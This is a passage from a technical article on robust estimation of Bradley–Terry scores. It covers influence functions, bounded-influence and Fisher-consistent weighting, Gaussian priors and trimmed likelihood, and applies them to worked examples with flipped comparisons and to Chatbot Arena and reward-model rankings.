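# Robust estimation of Bradley–Terry scores by trimming, bounded influence and divergences

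## The Bradley–Terry model and what a wrong comparison does to it

The Bradley–Terry model uses the results of pairwise comparisons to give each item a score, so that items with higher scores win more often. The items might be tennis players, wines at a tasting or answers from a chatbot. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Sports statisticians and psychologists have long used it. AI developers now also use it to rank language models by users' votes and to train reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge.

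The standard way to fit the scores is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded results most probable. This works well when every result comes from the model. In practice, judges misclick, annotators stop paying attention, someone enters a result the wrong way round, and occasionally a person votes to rig the ranking. Robust estimators replace maximum likelihood with methods that limit how much such results can distort the scores.

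### Scores, margins and pull

Write θᵢ for the score of item i. The model sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two items with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Fixing the scores therefore requires a convention, such as setting one item's score to 0.

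The margin m of a comparison is the winner's score minus the loser's. The fitted probability q = σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the observed result. If the favourite wins, m is positive and q is near 1, while an upset gives a negative m and a small q. Maximum likelihood minimises the log loss, which is the sum of −log q over all comparisons.

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − q). We call 1 − q the comparison's pull, which is how strongly it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's during fitting, and it can never exceed 1. A result with q = 0.95 has a pull of 0.05, while an upset with q = 0.05 has a pull of 0.95.

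Suppose an item has probability p of winning a given game. A win pulls its score up by 1 − p and a loss pulls it down by p, so the total pull over all its games is its number of wins minus the sum of its p's. At the maximum-likelihood scores this total is zero, so each item's recorded wins equal its expected wins under the model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this reading of the likelihood equations to Stephen Fienberg. For a fixed schedule of games, the maximum-likelihood scores therefore depend only on each item's total number of wins, not on which opponents it beat.

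### When finite scores exist

Sometimes no finite scores maximise the likelihood. The comparison graph, with its results marked, has a point for each item and an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite maximum-likelihood scores exist and are unique exactly when every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) express this condition as strong connectivity in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*.

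*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains when the likelihood has no unique maximum. If the items can be split into two groups that were never compared with each other, the data cannot place one group relative to the other. If the groups were compared but one won every time, as happens when a single item is undefeated, raising all of the winning group's scores together always increases the likelihood, so no finite scores maximize it.

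Butler and Whelan show what one can still estimate in such cases. If chains of wins run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, the item at the winning end has a fitted probability of winning of exactly 1, and if there is no chain either way, the data don't determine the probability. One can set aside the games with fitted probability 0 or 1 and fit the rest as usual. The problem arises in large pools with big gaps in strength, so Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, study the MLE's existence without the common assumption that winning probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

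A wrong comparison can turn an infinite estimate into a finite one. Suppose an item with true score 5 plays 20 games against an opponent of known score 0. It wins all 20 with probability 87%, and its maximum-likelihood score is then infinite. If one of those wins is recorded as a loss, the score becomes log 19, or about 2.9. This is about 2 too low, but it looks ordinary, so the analyst gets no warning of the error.

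### Contamination and the influence function

Statisticians usually describe bad data as a mixture. A share 1 − ε of the comparisons comes from the model's distribution G, and a share ε, the contamination rate, comes from some other distribution C:

G_ε = (1 − ε)G + εC.

C may be anything, including annotators who choose at random, a campaign to promote one item, or honest judgements that no set of scores can reproduce. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as an example of the last case, because its preferences form a cycle. The contamination discussed most often below is the flip, a comparison recorded with its winner and loser swapped.

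Let T(G) be the scores an estimator returns when it has unlimited data from G. The estimator is Fisher-consistent if T(G_θ) = θ whenever the data come from the model with scores θ. Maximum likelihood is Fisher-consistent because the expected pull at the true scores is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. A robust estimator may not be. For example, shrinking the pull of every upset reduces the effect of favourites' losses but not of their wins, so the fitted gaps come out too wide even on clean data.

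The influence function measures how fast the estimate moves when one adds a little contamination of a particular kind:

IF(z) = the limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)G + εδ_z) − T(G)]/ε,

where δ_z is the distribution that produces comparison z every time. Robustness also has a price, and efficiency measures it:

efficiency = variance of maximum likelihood / variance of the robust estimator,

with both variances taken on clean data. At an efficiency of 0.9, the robust estimator needs about 11% more comparisons to match the precision of maximum likelihood.

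To get the influence function of the Bradley–Terry scores, it helps to treat the model as logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, do this by writing each comparison as a vector x with a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. If the 1 always marks the winner, the margin is xᵀθ and the influence function of maximum likelihood is

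IF = H⁻¹ x (1 − q), with H = E[q(1 − q) x xᵀ],

where one score stays fixed so that H has an inverse. The three factors are the pull 1 − q, the vector x through which the comparison enters, and the inverse of H, the information that an average comparison carries about the scores.

### Bounded pull and unbounded leverage

In the plain model, the first two factors are bounded, because the pull cannot exceed 1 and x has length √2 for every comparison. The remaining factor, H, depends on the comparison graph.

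H can be treated as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire of conductance q(1 − q). One additional win of i over j then changes the estimated difference θᵢ − θⱼ by approximately 1 − q times the effective resistance between i and j, which is the resistance measured across the whole network. Han and colleagues use the same quantity, together with a term for the overall connectivity of the graph, to bound the error of maximum likelihood. Their account also implies that, to first order, a comparison between i and j shifts θᵢ − θⱼ at least as much as any other score difference. An item with many evenly matched games has low resistance to the rest of the network, but one with a few lopsided games has high resistance, so a single wrong result can move its score a long way, though still by a finite amount.

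Reward models differ on this point because they compute an answer's score from features of the prompt and the answer, with parameters that all answers share. Fang and colleagues write the probability that a beats b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the learned reward function and a and b are prompt–answer pairs. If r is linear in some features, a comparison enters the fit through the winner's features minus the loser's. If r is a neural network, the comparison enters through the gradient of r(a) − r(b). Neither vector has a fixed length. Statisticians call a data point with an unusually large vector a leverage point.

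For a reward function r = βφ, with one feature φ, one parameter β and a true β of 1, a correctly labelled pair whose feature values differ by 10 has a pull of about 0.00005. The pull times the feature gap is 0.0005, so the pair hardly affects β. If the label is flipped, the product is 10. A flipped pair with a feature gap of 1 gives only 0.73, so the first error distorts the estimate of β as much as nearly fourteen of the second. Because every answer's score depends on β, one wrong label affects all the scores.

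Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, present the same contrast for logistic regression in general, following earlier work by Christophe Croux and Gentiane Haesbroeck. "Good" leverage points, whose outcomes agree with the model, have bounded influence on maximum likelihood, while the influence of "bad" ones grows without limit as their covariate vector grows. The paper also calls the factor that depends only on the fitted score and the outcome unbounded for maximum likelihood, which seems to be a slip. In the paper's own formula, this factor reduces to the fitted probability minus the outcome. That is the pull, apart from its sign, and it never exceeds 1 in size, so the unbounded growth comes from the covariate vector.

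### Why a bounded influence can still do harm

Every comparison in the plain model has bounded influence, which is the usual first requirement in robust statistics, but the literature on logistic regression suggests that this is not enough to make an estimator robust. *New robust statistical procedures for polytomous logistic regression models* (2017), which treats outcomes with several categories, notes that maximum likelihood is highly non-robust to misclassified outcomes even though their influence on it is bounded. *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024) makes the same point and compares estimators by simulation.

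Part of the explanation is that a bound doesn't determine which results have the most influence. Under maximum likelihood, the pull 1 − q rises towards 1 as a result becomes less probable, so the results most likely to be errors have the most influence. An estimator is called redescending if its influence falls back to zero for very improbable results, and maximum likelihood is not redescending. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (2022) proves the corresponding theorem for outcomes on a graded scale.

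A small example shows how wrong comparisons affect an estimate, and later sections apply their estimators to it. An item of true score 0 plays 100 games against an opponent of known score 0 and wins 50. It also plays 100 games against an opponent of known score −3. It wins each of these with probability σ(3) = 0.953, so it should win about 95. Suppose it wins 95, but 15 of those wins are recorded as losses, leaving 80 recorded wins.

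With the opponents' scores known, only one number θ needs estimating, and the rule that recorded wins equal expected wins gives

100σ(θ) + 100σ(θ + 3) = 130.

The solution is θ = −0.506, about half a point too low. Without the flips, the right-hand side would be 145 and the solution would be −0.009.

| Opponent's score | Games | Recorded wins | Expected wins at θ = 0 | Expected wins at θ = −0.506 |
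|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50.0 | 37.6 |
| −3 | 100 | 80 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| Both | 200 | 130 | 145.3 | 130.0 |

The fitted score underpredicts wins in the even games by about 12 and overpredicts wins in the lopsided games by the same number. The item's score would be 0 if fitted to the even games alone and −1.61 if fitted to the lopsided games alone.

At θ = 0, a win over the weak opponent pulls the score up by 0.047 and a loss pulls it down by 0.953, so each flip changes the total pull by exactly 1. The resulting shift in the score is about this change divided by the information in the data, which is the sum of q(1 − q) over all games. An even game contributes 0.25 and a lopsided one 0.045, and the total is 29.5. One flip therefore moves the score by about 1/29.5 = 0.034, and fifteen move it by about 0.51, which is close to the exact answer. The lopsided games supply only 15%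 of the information, but a flip in one of them moves the score as much as a flip in any other game.

Random flips also don't cancel out in lopsided games. If a share ε of records flips at random, an item's apparent winning probability changes from p to p + ε(1 − 2p). At p = 0.5 it stays the same, because on average as many losses turn into wins as wins into losses, but at p = 0.953 nearly every flip turns a win into a loss. Careless annotation that flipped one in six of the 200 records, without favouring any item, would give an expected 50 wins against the equal opponent and 80 against the weak one, which are the totals in the table.

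The standard error of θ is about 0.18 here, so the shift is between two and three standard errors. More data would not reduce the shift if the proportion of flipped results stayed the same. With ten times as many games in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.06 but the estimate would stay at −0.506, so the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value.

A different record, in which the item wins 35 of the even games and 95 of the lopsided ones, also totals 130 wins, so maximum likelihood again gives −0.506. This time the fit is good, with 37.6 and 92.4 wins expected, and a score near −0.5 is sensible. In the first record, about fifteen of the losses are very improbable given the fifty–fifty split in the even games. A robust estimator can use this difference between the two records, but maximum likelihood discards it.

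Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a platform on which users compare answers from two language models. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes recorded losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to far weaker models, Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). To find the most influential votes, the researchers approximated each vote's influence, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model without those two votes to confirm the change.

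Two votes could decide first place only because the leading models were nearly level. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. There is also no proof that the two votes were mistakes. A strong language model used as a judge rated them atypical, but a user may have preferred the weaker model's answer, and occasional upsets are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. An estimator that uses only the results cannot distinguish a rare honest upset from a flipped vote, so it can only adjust how much weight such an improbable result receives.

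## Estimators that limit the pull of each comparison

Under maximum likelihood, the pull of a comparison keeps growing as its result becomes less probable. Peter Huber's theory of robust regression suggests an obvious remedy, which is to leave ordinary results alone and stop the pull from growing beyond a constant c. The pull becomes

min(1 − q, c), with c between 0.5 and 1.

At c = 0.8, every result with a fitted probability below 0.2 has a pull of 0.8, whether that probability is one in ten or one in a million. The loss with this pull is the log loss for ordinary margins and a straight line for very negative ones:

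loss(m) = −log σ(m) when m ≥ m_c,

loss(m) = −log(1 − c) + c(m_c − m) when m < m_c,

where m_c = log((1 − c)/c) is the margin at which 1 − q equals c. This curve is still convex (it never bends downwards), so a fitting program cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

In the earlier example, fifteen flipped results in lopsided games lowered an item's score from about 0 to −0.506. A cap of 0.8 raises the estimate only to −0.42, because it reduces the pull of each flip slightly, from about 0.92 to 0.8.

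### The cap as a penalised shift

The same loss arises from a different idea. Give each comparison its own shift γ, which the fit may add to the margin at a price of c|γ|, and minimise

−log σ(m + γ) + c|γ|

over the scores and the shifts together. With the scores held fixed, one can solve for each shift on its own. Raising γ above zero lowers the log loss at the rate 1 − σ(m + γ) and costs c per unit, so it pays only while 1 − σ(m + γ) exceeds c. If m is above m_c, the best shift is zero. If m is below m_c, the best shift is m_c − m, which lifts the margin exactly to m_c. The comparison then costs −log(1 − c) + c(m_c − m), which is the straight line above. Lee, MacEachern and Jung (2012), in *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency*, derive this for logistic regression and for a wide class of other convex losses.

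The same equivalence appears in research on crowdsourced ranking, where *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015) describes robust ranking with Huber's loss as a LASSO problem, a regression whose absolute-value penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The paper uses squared error on the comparisons instead of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but the shifts serve the same purpose.

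Shifts are attractive because they flag suspect results. Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, fitted such a model to gene-expression data from 62 tissue samples. Other evidence suggested that nine of the samples were mislabelled. The seven nonzero shifts all belonged to these suspect samples, and their signs matched the direction of the mislabelling. A nonzero shift is weak evidence by itself, though, because every result with q below 1 − c gets one. If the favourite wins 90% of the time and c = 0.8, a tenth of clean results receive a shift.

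In Tibshirani's simulations with 10 features and 500 training examples, flipping 30% of the labels in one class cut the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression from 96.6% to 80.4%. Adding the shifts raised it to 84.2%, and did not hurt accuracy when no labels were flipped. With 50 features and the same kind of flips, the shifts raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 81.1%, while a model that estimates the flipping probabilities directly reached 87.1%. That simulation matched the flipping model's assumptions. When she instead flipped every negative example in one region of feature space, the shift model was slightly more accurate, at 91.7% against 91.2%.

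### The cap alone is biased

Suppose i beats j with true probability 0.9 and the cap is 0.8. With unlimited clean data, the fit settles on the probability s at which the pulls from wins and losses balance. A win pulls by 1 − s, as usual. A loss would pull by s, which is above the cap, so it pulls by 0.8:

0.9(1 − s) = 0.1 × 0.8, which gives s = 0.911.

The fitted score gap is 2.33 instead of 2.20. In general, the fitted gap is correct for pairings with a true win probability between 1 − c and c. Outside that range it is too wide by log(1/c − e^(−m)), where m is the true gap, so the error never exceeds log(1/c), which is 0.22 at c = 0.8.

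An error of this size can still reverse a ranking. Suppose A is 3.00 above B, A′ is 1.52 above D, and D is 1.52 above B. A′ is then the best item, at 3.04 above B. If only these three pairs are compared, the capped fit puts A at 3.18 above B and A′ at only 3.10, so it wrongly ranks A first, and more data will not correct the order.

Lee and colleagues call their linearised loss Fisher-consistent in the sense that it correctly predicts the more probable outcome, which is all a classifier needs. The cap still allows this in a single pairing, since probabilities of 0.911 and 0.9 give the same favourite, but Bradley–Terry scores combine probabilities across pairings, so the probabilities themselves must be right. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) similarly criticises the LASSO version for squared error as always biased.

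### Corrections from logistic regression

Statisticians working on logistic regression removed this bias in several ways. Below, y is 1 if the first-listed item wins and 0 if it loses, p is its fitted probability of winning, and x is the comparison's feature vector.

Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, required the expected contribution to be zero for each x separately. For plain Bradley–Terry scores, that means pairing by pairing. Their estimator multiplies each contribution by

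min{1, c / (|y − p − d| · √(xᵀA⁻¹x))},

where d recentres the residual and the matrix A sets the scale on which the size of x counts. According to Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, this is the most efficient consistent M-estimator with a bounded influence function. (An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses or solves a sum of equations, one term per observation.) The drawback is that A is defined only implicitly, which makes the computation complicated.

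Eva Cantoni and Elvezio Ronchetti (2001) applied Huber's cap to the standardised residual r = (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)). Up to notation, the form in *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) is

Σ [ψ_c(r)√(p(1 − p)) − a] v(x) x = 0,

where ψ_c(r) equals r between −c and c and stays at ±c outside. The constant a is the expected value of the term before it, so subtracting it removes the bias. The factor v(x) is a separate weight on the features. As *Just Identified Indirect Inference Estimator* (2022) explains, the user picks c to balance robustness against lost efficiency.

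Ana Bianco and Víctor Yohai (1996) changed the loss instead. They passed the log loss through a bounded, nondecreasing function ρ and added a correction:

ρ(−log q) + G(q) + G(1 − q), where G(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ψ(−log u) du and ψ is the derivative of ρ.

Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, list familiar special cases. Taking ρ(t) = t gives maximum likelihood, ρ(t) = 1 − e^(−t) gives least squares on the probabilities, and another choice gives the density power divergence estimator, which has its own section below.

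With a bounded loss, robust scores may fail to exist even when maximum-likelihood scores do, because results that contradict scores tending to infinity add only a finite amount to the loss. Croux and Haesbroeck (2003), in *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, supplied a fast algorithm and a ρ for which the robust estimate exists exactly when the maximum-likelihood estimate does. The derivative of this ρ is ψ(t) = exp(−√max(t, c)), which is constant for ordinary results and then falls slowly as t grows.

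These methods all limit the effect of an improbable result, but limiting the effect of an extreme x takes a separate step. Croux and Haesbroeck showed that the Bianco–Yohai estimator has unbounded influence if the features are unbounded, so they multiplied each term by a weight that falls as x moves away from the bulk of the data. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* shows that the influence of the Cantoni–Ronchetti estimator is at most 2cK/λ, where c caps the standardised residual, K bounds the length of v(x)x, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix.

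Feature weights suit reward models, where the main risk is comparisons with high leverage, but they can do harm in the plain model, where every x has the same length. Victoria-Feser's feature weight depends on xᵀQ⁻¹x, where Q is the covariance matrix of the contributions. Before any down-weighting, this is proportional to the effective resistance between the two items. Her weight would therefore down-weight comparisons between poorly connected items, even though those comparisons are often the only evidence about the items.

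### The weight belongs to the pairing

These estimators look different, but with only two possible outcomes they have little room to differ. Suppose a comparison of i with j pushes i's score up by A when i wins and down by B when i loses. If i wins with probability p, consistency requires pA = (1 − p)B. The only solutions are A = k(1 − p) and B = kp, with the same factor k for both results. Maximum likelihood has k = 1. Since it shouldn't matter which item the analyst lists first, k must be the same at p and 1 − p. A Fisher-consistent pull that depends only on the fitted probability therefore has the form

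w(q)(1 − q), with w(q) = w(1 − q).

The weight depends on how lopsided the pairing is, not on who won. If a 95–5 favourite loses, the estimator discounts that upset by the same factor as the favourite's wins.

A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest at the true probability. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) credit earlier work by Shuford and colleagues with the theorem that every differentiable proper loss comes from a single weight function shared by the two outcomes. The loss treats the outcomes symmetrically exactly when this function is symmetric. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) restates the theorem with a proof. Reid and Williamson take slopes with respect to the probability q, so one multiplies their weight by q(1 − q) to get w. Squared error then has w = q(1 − q). A loss used in boosting has w = 1/√(q(1 − q)), which gives lopsided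 pairings extra weight, so a Fisher-consistent loss can be less robust than maximum likelihood.

The formula also shows what the corrections do. Let h(q) be the factor by which an estimator, before correction, multiplies the pull of a result with fitted probability q. After correction, its weight is

w(q) = (1 − q)h(q) + q·h(1 − q).

This expression appears in Bianco and colleagues' estimating equations and, for a different estimator, in Victoria-Feser's covariance matrix. In a 95–5 pairing it equals 0.05·h(0.95) + 0.95·h(0.05), so both results get nearly the discount originally meant for the upset. For the Cantoni–Ronchetti estimator, when c is at least 1 and the cap applies to the less probable result, the weight is (1 − p) + c√(p(1 − p)), where p is the favourite's probability. With the correction, the pull of an upset falls to zero as p approaches 1, although Huber's cap alone does not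 redescend.

The weight w(q) = min(1, c/max(q, 1 − q)) repairs the simple cap in the same way. An upset still has a pull of at most c, and the pull of the favourite's wins shrinks in the same proportion. In the 90–10 pairing with c = 0.8, the favourite's losses each pull by 0.8 and its wins by 0.089 instead of 0.1, so the pulls cancel on average at the true probability. The repaired loss function remains convex.

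Convexity, however, limits how much a consistent estimator can discount a comparison. With a convex loss, an upset must pull at least as hard as a result in an even game. For a favourite with probability q, this means w(q)·q ≥ w(½)/2, so a lopsided pairing keeps at least half the weight of an even one. Reid and Williamson prove a related theorem, that no convex proper loss is robust to misclassification noise. Stronger protection therefore requires a non-convex loss, which may have several local minima. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, names squared error as a robust alternative to log loss for fitting scores, and states that the fitting problem is convex if the loss is strictly convex in the probability. Squared error with the logistic function is a counterexample, because its pull is proportional to p(1 − p)², where p is the probability given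 to the observed result, and this falls as p drops below one third.

The running example, in which the item's true score is 0, shows what the weights achieve.

| Estimator | Weight of a lopsided game relative to an even one | Estimate | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | −0.51 | 1 |
| Repaired cap, c = 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.34 | 0.97 |
| Bianco–Yohai with Croux and Haesbroeck's ρ, c = 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
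| Cantoni–Ronchetti, c = 1.2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.93 |

The weights and efficiencies are for a score of 0. For one unknown score, the large-sample variance that Bianco and colleagues give leads to an efficiency of (Σuw)²/(Σu · Σuw²), where u = p(1 − p) and w is the weight for each game. The efficiency equals 1 only if every pairing has the same weight, so some loss on clean data is unavoidable.

No convex loss can do better than the repaired cap at c = 0.5, which removes about a third of the error. The estimators below it in the table remove more by using non-convex losses.

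These estimators do well here partly because the flips are in the lopsided games. Suppose instead that fifteen flips in the even games had produced the same record of 35 even-game and 95 lopsided-game wins. Maximum likelihood still gives −0.51, but the Cantoni–Ronchetti estimate is now slightly worse, at −0.56, because it gives the most weight to the even games, which are now the corrupted ones. This weighting makes sense for random flips, which cancel on average in even games but not in lopsided ones, but someone rigging the votes could choose to put the flips in the even games.

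### Why robustness needs cycles

Because the weight belongs to the pairing, each item's equation becomes

Σ_j w(p_ij)(wins_ij − n_ij·p_ij) = 0,

where i played j n_ij times, won wins_ij of those games and has a fitted probability p_ij of winning each one. Now draw a line between every two items with at least one comparison. If the lines form no closed loop, one can choose the score gap for each pairing freely, and so match every p_ij to the observed share of wins. Every bracket is then zero and the weights have no effect. As long as no pairing is completely one-sided, this solution is also the maximum-likelihood one, and it minimises any proper loss. On such a graph, all the consistent estimators in this section agree exactly with maximum likelihood.

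In the running example, the two opponents' known scores supply the missing link. If those scores were unknown and the opponents had never met, the 80–20 record would give the weak opponent an estimated score log 4, or 1.39 points, below the item's, instead of 3 points below. Changing w would not alter this, nor would more games between the same two players with the same share of flips. The same is true of any single pairing that connects two otherwise separate parts of a larger graph.

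Comparisons that form a loop can be checked against each other, because the score gaps around the loop must add up to zero. In a single loop, the estimating equations make the weighted surplus, w(p)(wins − expected wins), equal in size for every pairing. A pairing with a small weight can therefore have a large discrepancy while the others fit closely. In the Cantoni–Ronchetti fit above, the item has 4.8 more wins than expected in the even games and 14.3 fewer in the lopsided ones, but after weighting both discrepancies are 4.8 in size. A single loop can show that the results are inconsistent, but not which pairing is responsible. The estimator puts most of the discrepancy on the most lopsided pairing by default, and only further loops could show whether that is right.

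*Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) ranks by squared error and splits the comparisons into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can. It then looks for a few outliers that account for the cyclic part. On tennis results, the Huber-type LASSO left the top six players in the same order as least squares. A less biased algorithm put Juan Martín del Potro fifth, above Robin Söderling.

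### Victoria-Feser's simulations

Victoria-Feser compared maximum likelihood with three robust estimators for logistic regression. The one she calls Huber weights only the residuals, as Cantoni and Ronchetti do. The one she calls Mallows adds separate feature weights, and the third is the optimal estimator of Künsch and colleagues. She tuned all three to an efficiency of 0.85. The data had a constant and two standard normal features, with coefficients (2, 3, 1) or (−2, 1, 3) and samples of 100, 50 or 25. She flipped up to 5% of the responses, replaced up to 5% of the values of a feature with 10, or did both. With samples of 25, every method was unstable even on clean data.

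With coefficients (2, 3, 1) and 100 observations, all four estimators stayed almost unbiased with up to 5% flips. With (−2, 1, 3), or with 50 observations, 1% flips could bias maximum likelihood, while the robust estimators stayed reliable up to 3% or 4%. Victoria-Feser says she cannot explain why the coefficients matter so much. With extreme feature values, only the Mallows version stayed reliable, up to at least 3%, and in the combined tests it withstood at least 3% of each kind of error. Contamination also made the standard errors too small, so a distorted coefficient could look more certain than one estimated from clean data.

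For plain Bradley–Terry scores, the relevant results are those for flips, where the three robust estimators performed about equally well. The Mallows version's advantage is in handling extreme features, which plain comparisons do not have. Her design also favoured robust methods, because it had 50 or 100 different feature vectors and only three coefficients to estimate. A sparse comparison graph has far less redundancy.

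Victoria-Feser's real data show how hard it is to choose among robust fits when the true coefficients are unknown. In a survey of 135 expectant mothers about breastfeeding, the coefficient for the age at which they left education was 0.17 under maximum likelihood, 0.38 with residual weights, 0.25 with the optimal estimator and 0.83 with the Mallows version. Only the residual-weights and Mallows estimates were statistically significant. She prefers the Mallows estimate but says there is no definite answer.

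### Bounding the effect of a comparison with a prior

Another kind of protection strengthens the comparison graph instead of limiting the pull of each comparison. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) give every score a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ² and take the most probable scores given the data. The prior adds θ²/(2τ²) per item to the loss. In the electrical picture, it corresponds to a wire of conductance 1/τ² from every item to a common ground, so the resistance between two items cannot exceed 2τ², however few games they have played.

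The penalised loss curves upwards by at least 1/τ² in every direction, and adding, deleting or flipping one comparison changes its gradient by a vector of length at most √2, so the whole vector of scores moves by at most √2·τ². Fageot and colleagues prove a more general theorem for a family of models that also covers graded comparisons. For Bradley–Terry, the theorem's constant is twice as large on the scale used here. They also prove that winning more comparisons always raises an item's score. Tournesol, a platform whose users compare videos, uses a model from this family.

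For the earlier item with a true score of 5 and 20 straight wins, a single flip lowered the maximum-likelihood score from infinity to 2.9. With τ² = 1, the same flip lowers the score only from 2.13 to 1.81, but both estimates are far below 5. A larger τ² would shrink the score less but also weaken the bound, which disappears as τ² goes to infinity.

The guarantee also covers one comparison at a time, so the bound for fifteen flips is fifteen times as large. In the running example, a prior with τ² = 1 moves the maximum-likelihood estimate only from −0.51 to −0.49, because the 200 games outweigh it. A prior mainly protects items with few games against single errors and does little against a steady share of flips in a large record.

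## Trimmed likelihood

The estimators in the previous section give suspicious comparisons less weight. Trimmed likelihood leaves the worst-fitting ones out completely. The analyst decides how many comparisons, K, to leave out of the total n. The estimator then chooses the scores θ and the set S of comparisons to keep by solving

minimise Σ_{k∈S} −log q_k(θ), over θ and over all sets S of n − K comparisons.

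For any given scores, the best set consists of the n − K comparisons with the smallest losses. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) gives each data point a weight between 0 and 1 instead of either keeping or dropping it. This doesn't change the minimum, because the loss is linear in the weights, so some best choice has every weight at 0 or 1.

Trimming is also closely related to the penalised shifts described earlier. If the margins of any K comparisons can be shifted without penalty and the rest cannot be shifted at all, the losses of those K comparisons can be made arbitrarily small, which amounts to deleting them. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* uses this idea with squared error, limiting the number of nonzero shifts, whereas the LASSO penalises their total size.

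### The alternating algorithm

There are about 10²² ways to leave out 15 comparisons from 200, so trying every set is hopeless. The usual algorithm alternates between the two choices:

1. Fit the scores by maximum likelihood to the comparisons currently kept, starting with all of them.
2. Compute the loss of every comparison under these scores, including those left out in the previous round.
3. Keep the n − K comparisons with the smallest losses, and repeat until the kept set stops changing.

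Xu, Yan and Yao (2014), in *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience*, applied this algorithm to crowdsourced comparisons, coding each result as +1 or −1 and using squared error. They proved that no round can increase the total loss on the kept set, because neither refitting nor exchanging a kept comparison for a left-out one with a smaller loss can increase it. There are finitely many sets, so the algorithm must stop. The same argument applies to the log loss as long as every refit has a finite solution.

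Xu and colleagues prove only that the algorithm reaches a local minimum, and even that requires it to try the alternatives when several comparisons tie for the last place in the kept set. If the algorithm wrongly leaves out a comparison, it may keep doing so, because scores fitted without that comparison can make it look improbable.

In the running example, the item's true score is 0, and 15 of its 20 recorded losses to the weak opponent are flipped wins. The table shows the solution with the lowest trimmed loss and the solution the algorithm reaches when started from the maximum-likelihood score.

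| Games left out | Score with the lowest trimmed loss | Score the algorithm reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 15 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 20 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 30 | +0.35 | −0.05 |

With K = 15, the algorithm drops fifteen losses to the weak opponent in the first round, refits and stops. It can't distinguish the flipped losses from the five genuine ones, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how many losses remain. The result is much better than the Cantoni–Ronchetti estimator's −0.19. With K = 20, the algorithm drops the genuine losses as well, so the item has an 80–0 record against the weak opponent and its score is too high.

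With K = 30, the algorithm must also drop ten of the even games. If the current score is below 0, the item's wins in those games are slightly less probable than its losses, so the algorithm drops ten wins and the score stays below 0. If the current score is above 0, the algorithm drops ten losses and the score rises to +0.35. Starting from the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is negative, the algorithm converges to −0.05. The trimmed loss there is 66.2, compared with 64.8 at +0.35. The true score is 0, so in this example a more thorough search that found the lower loss would give a worse estimate.

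Trimming the right number of games doesn't help if the flipped results look plausible. Suppose the fifteen flips are in the even games instead, so that the record shows 35 wins there and 95 against the weak opponent. With K = 15, the algorithm drops the five correctly recorded losses to the weak opponent and ten correctly recorded wins in the even games. It keeps every flipped result, and the estimate moves from −0.51 to −0.56. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a regression problem. Trimming with the true corruption rate did best when the corrupted labels had large random errors, but not when each corrupted label moved by a fixed amount in the direction most likely to change the resulting decision.

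### Why trimming removes honest upsets

A comparison has only two possible results, and the less probable one always has the larger loss, so trimming removes upsets first, whether or not they are mistakes. In ordinary regression, large errors can fall on both sides of the line, and removing them doesn't necessarily tilt the line.

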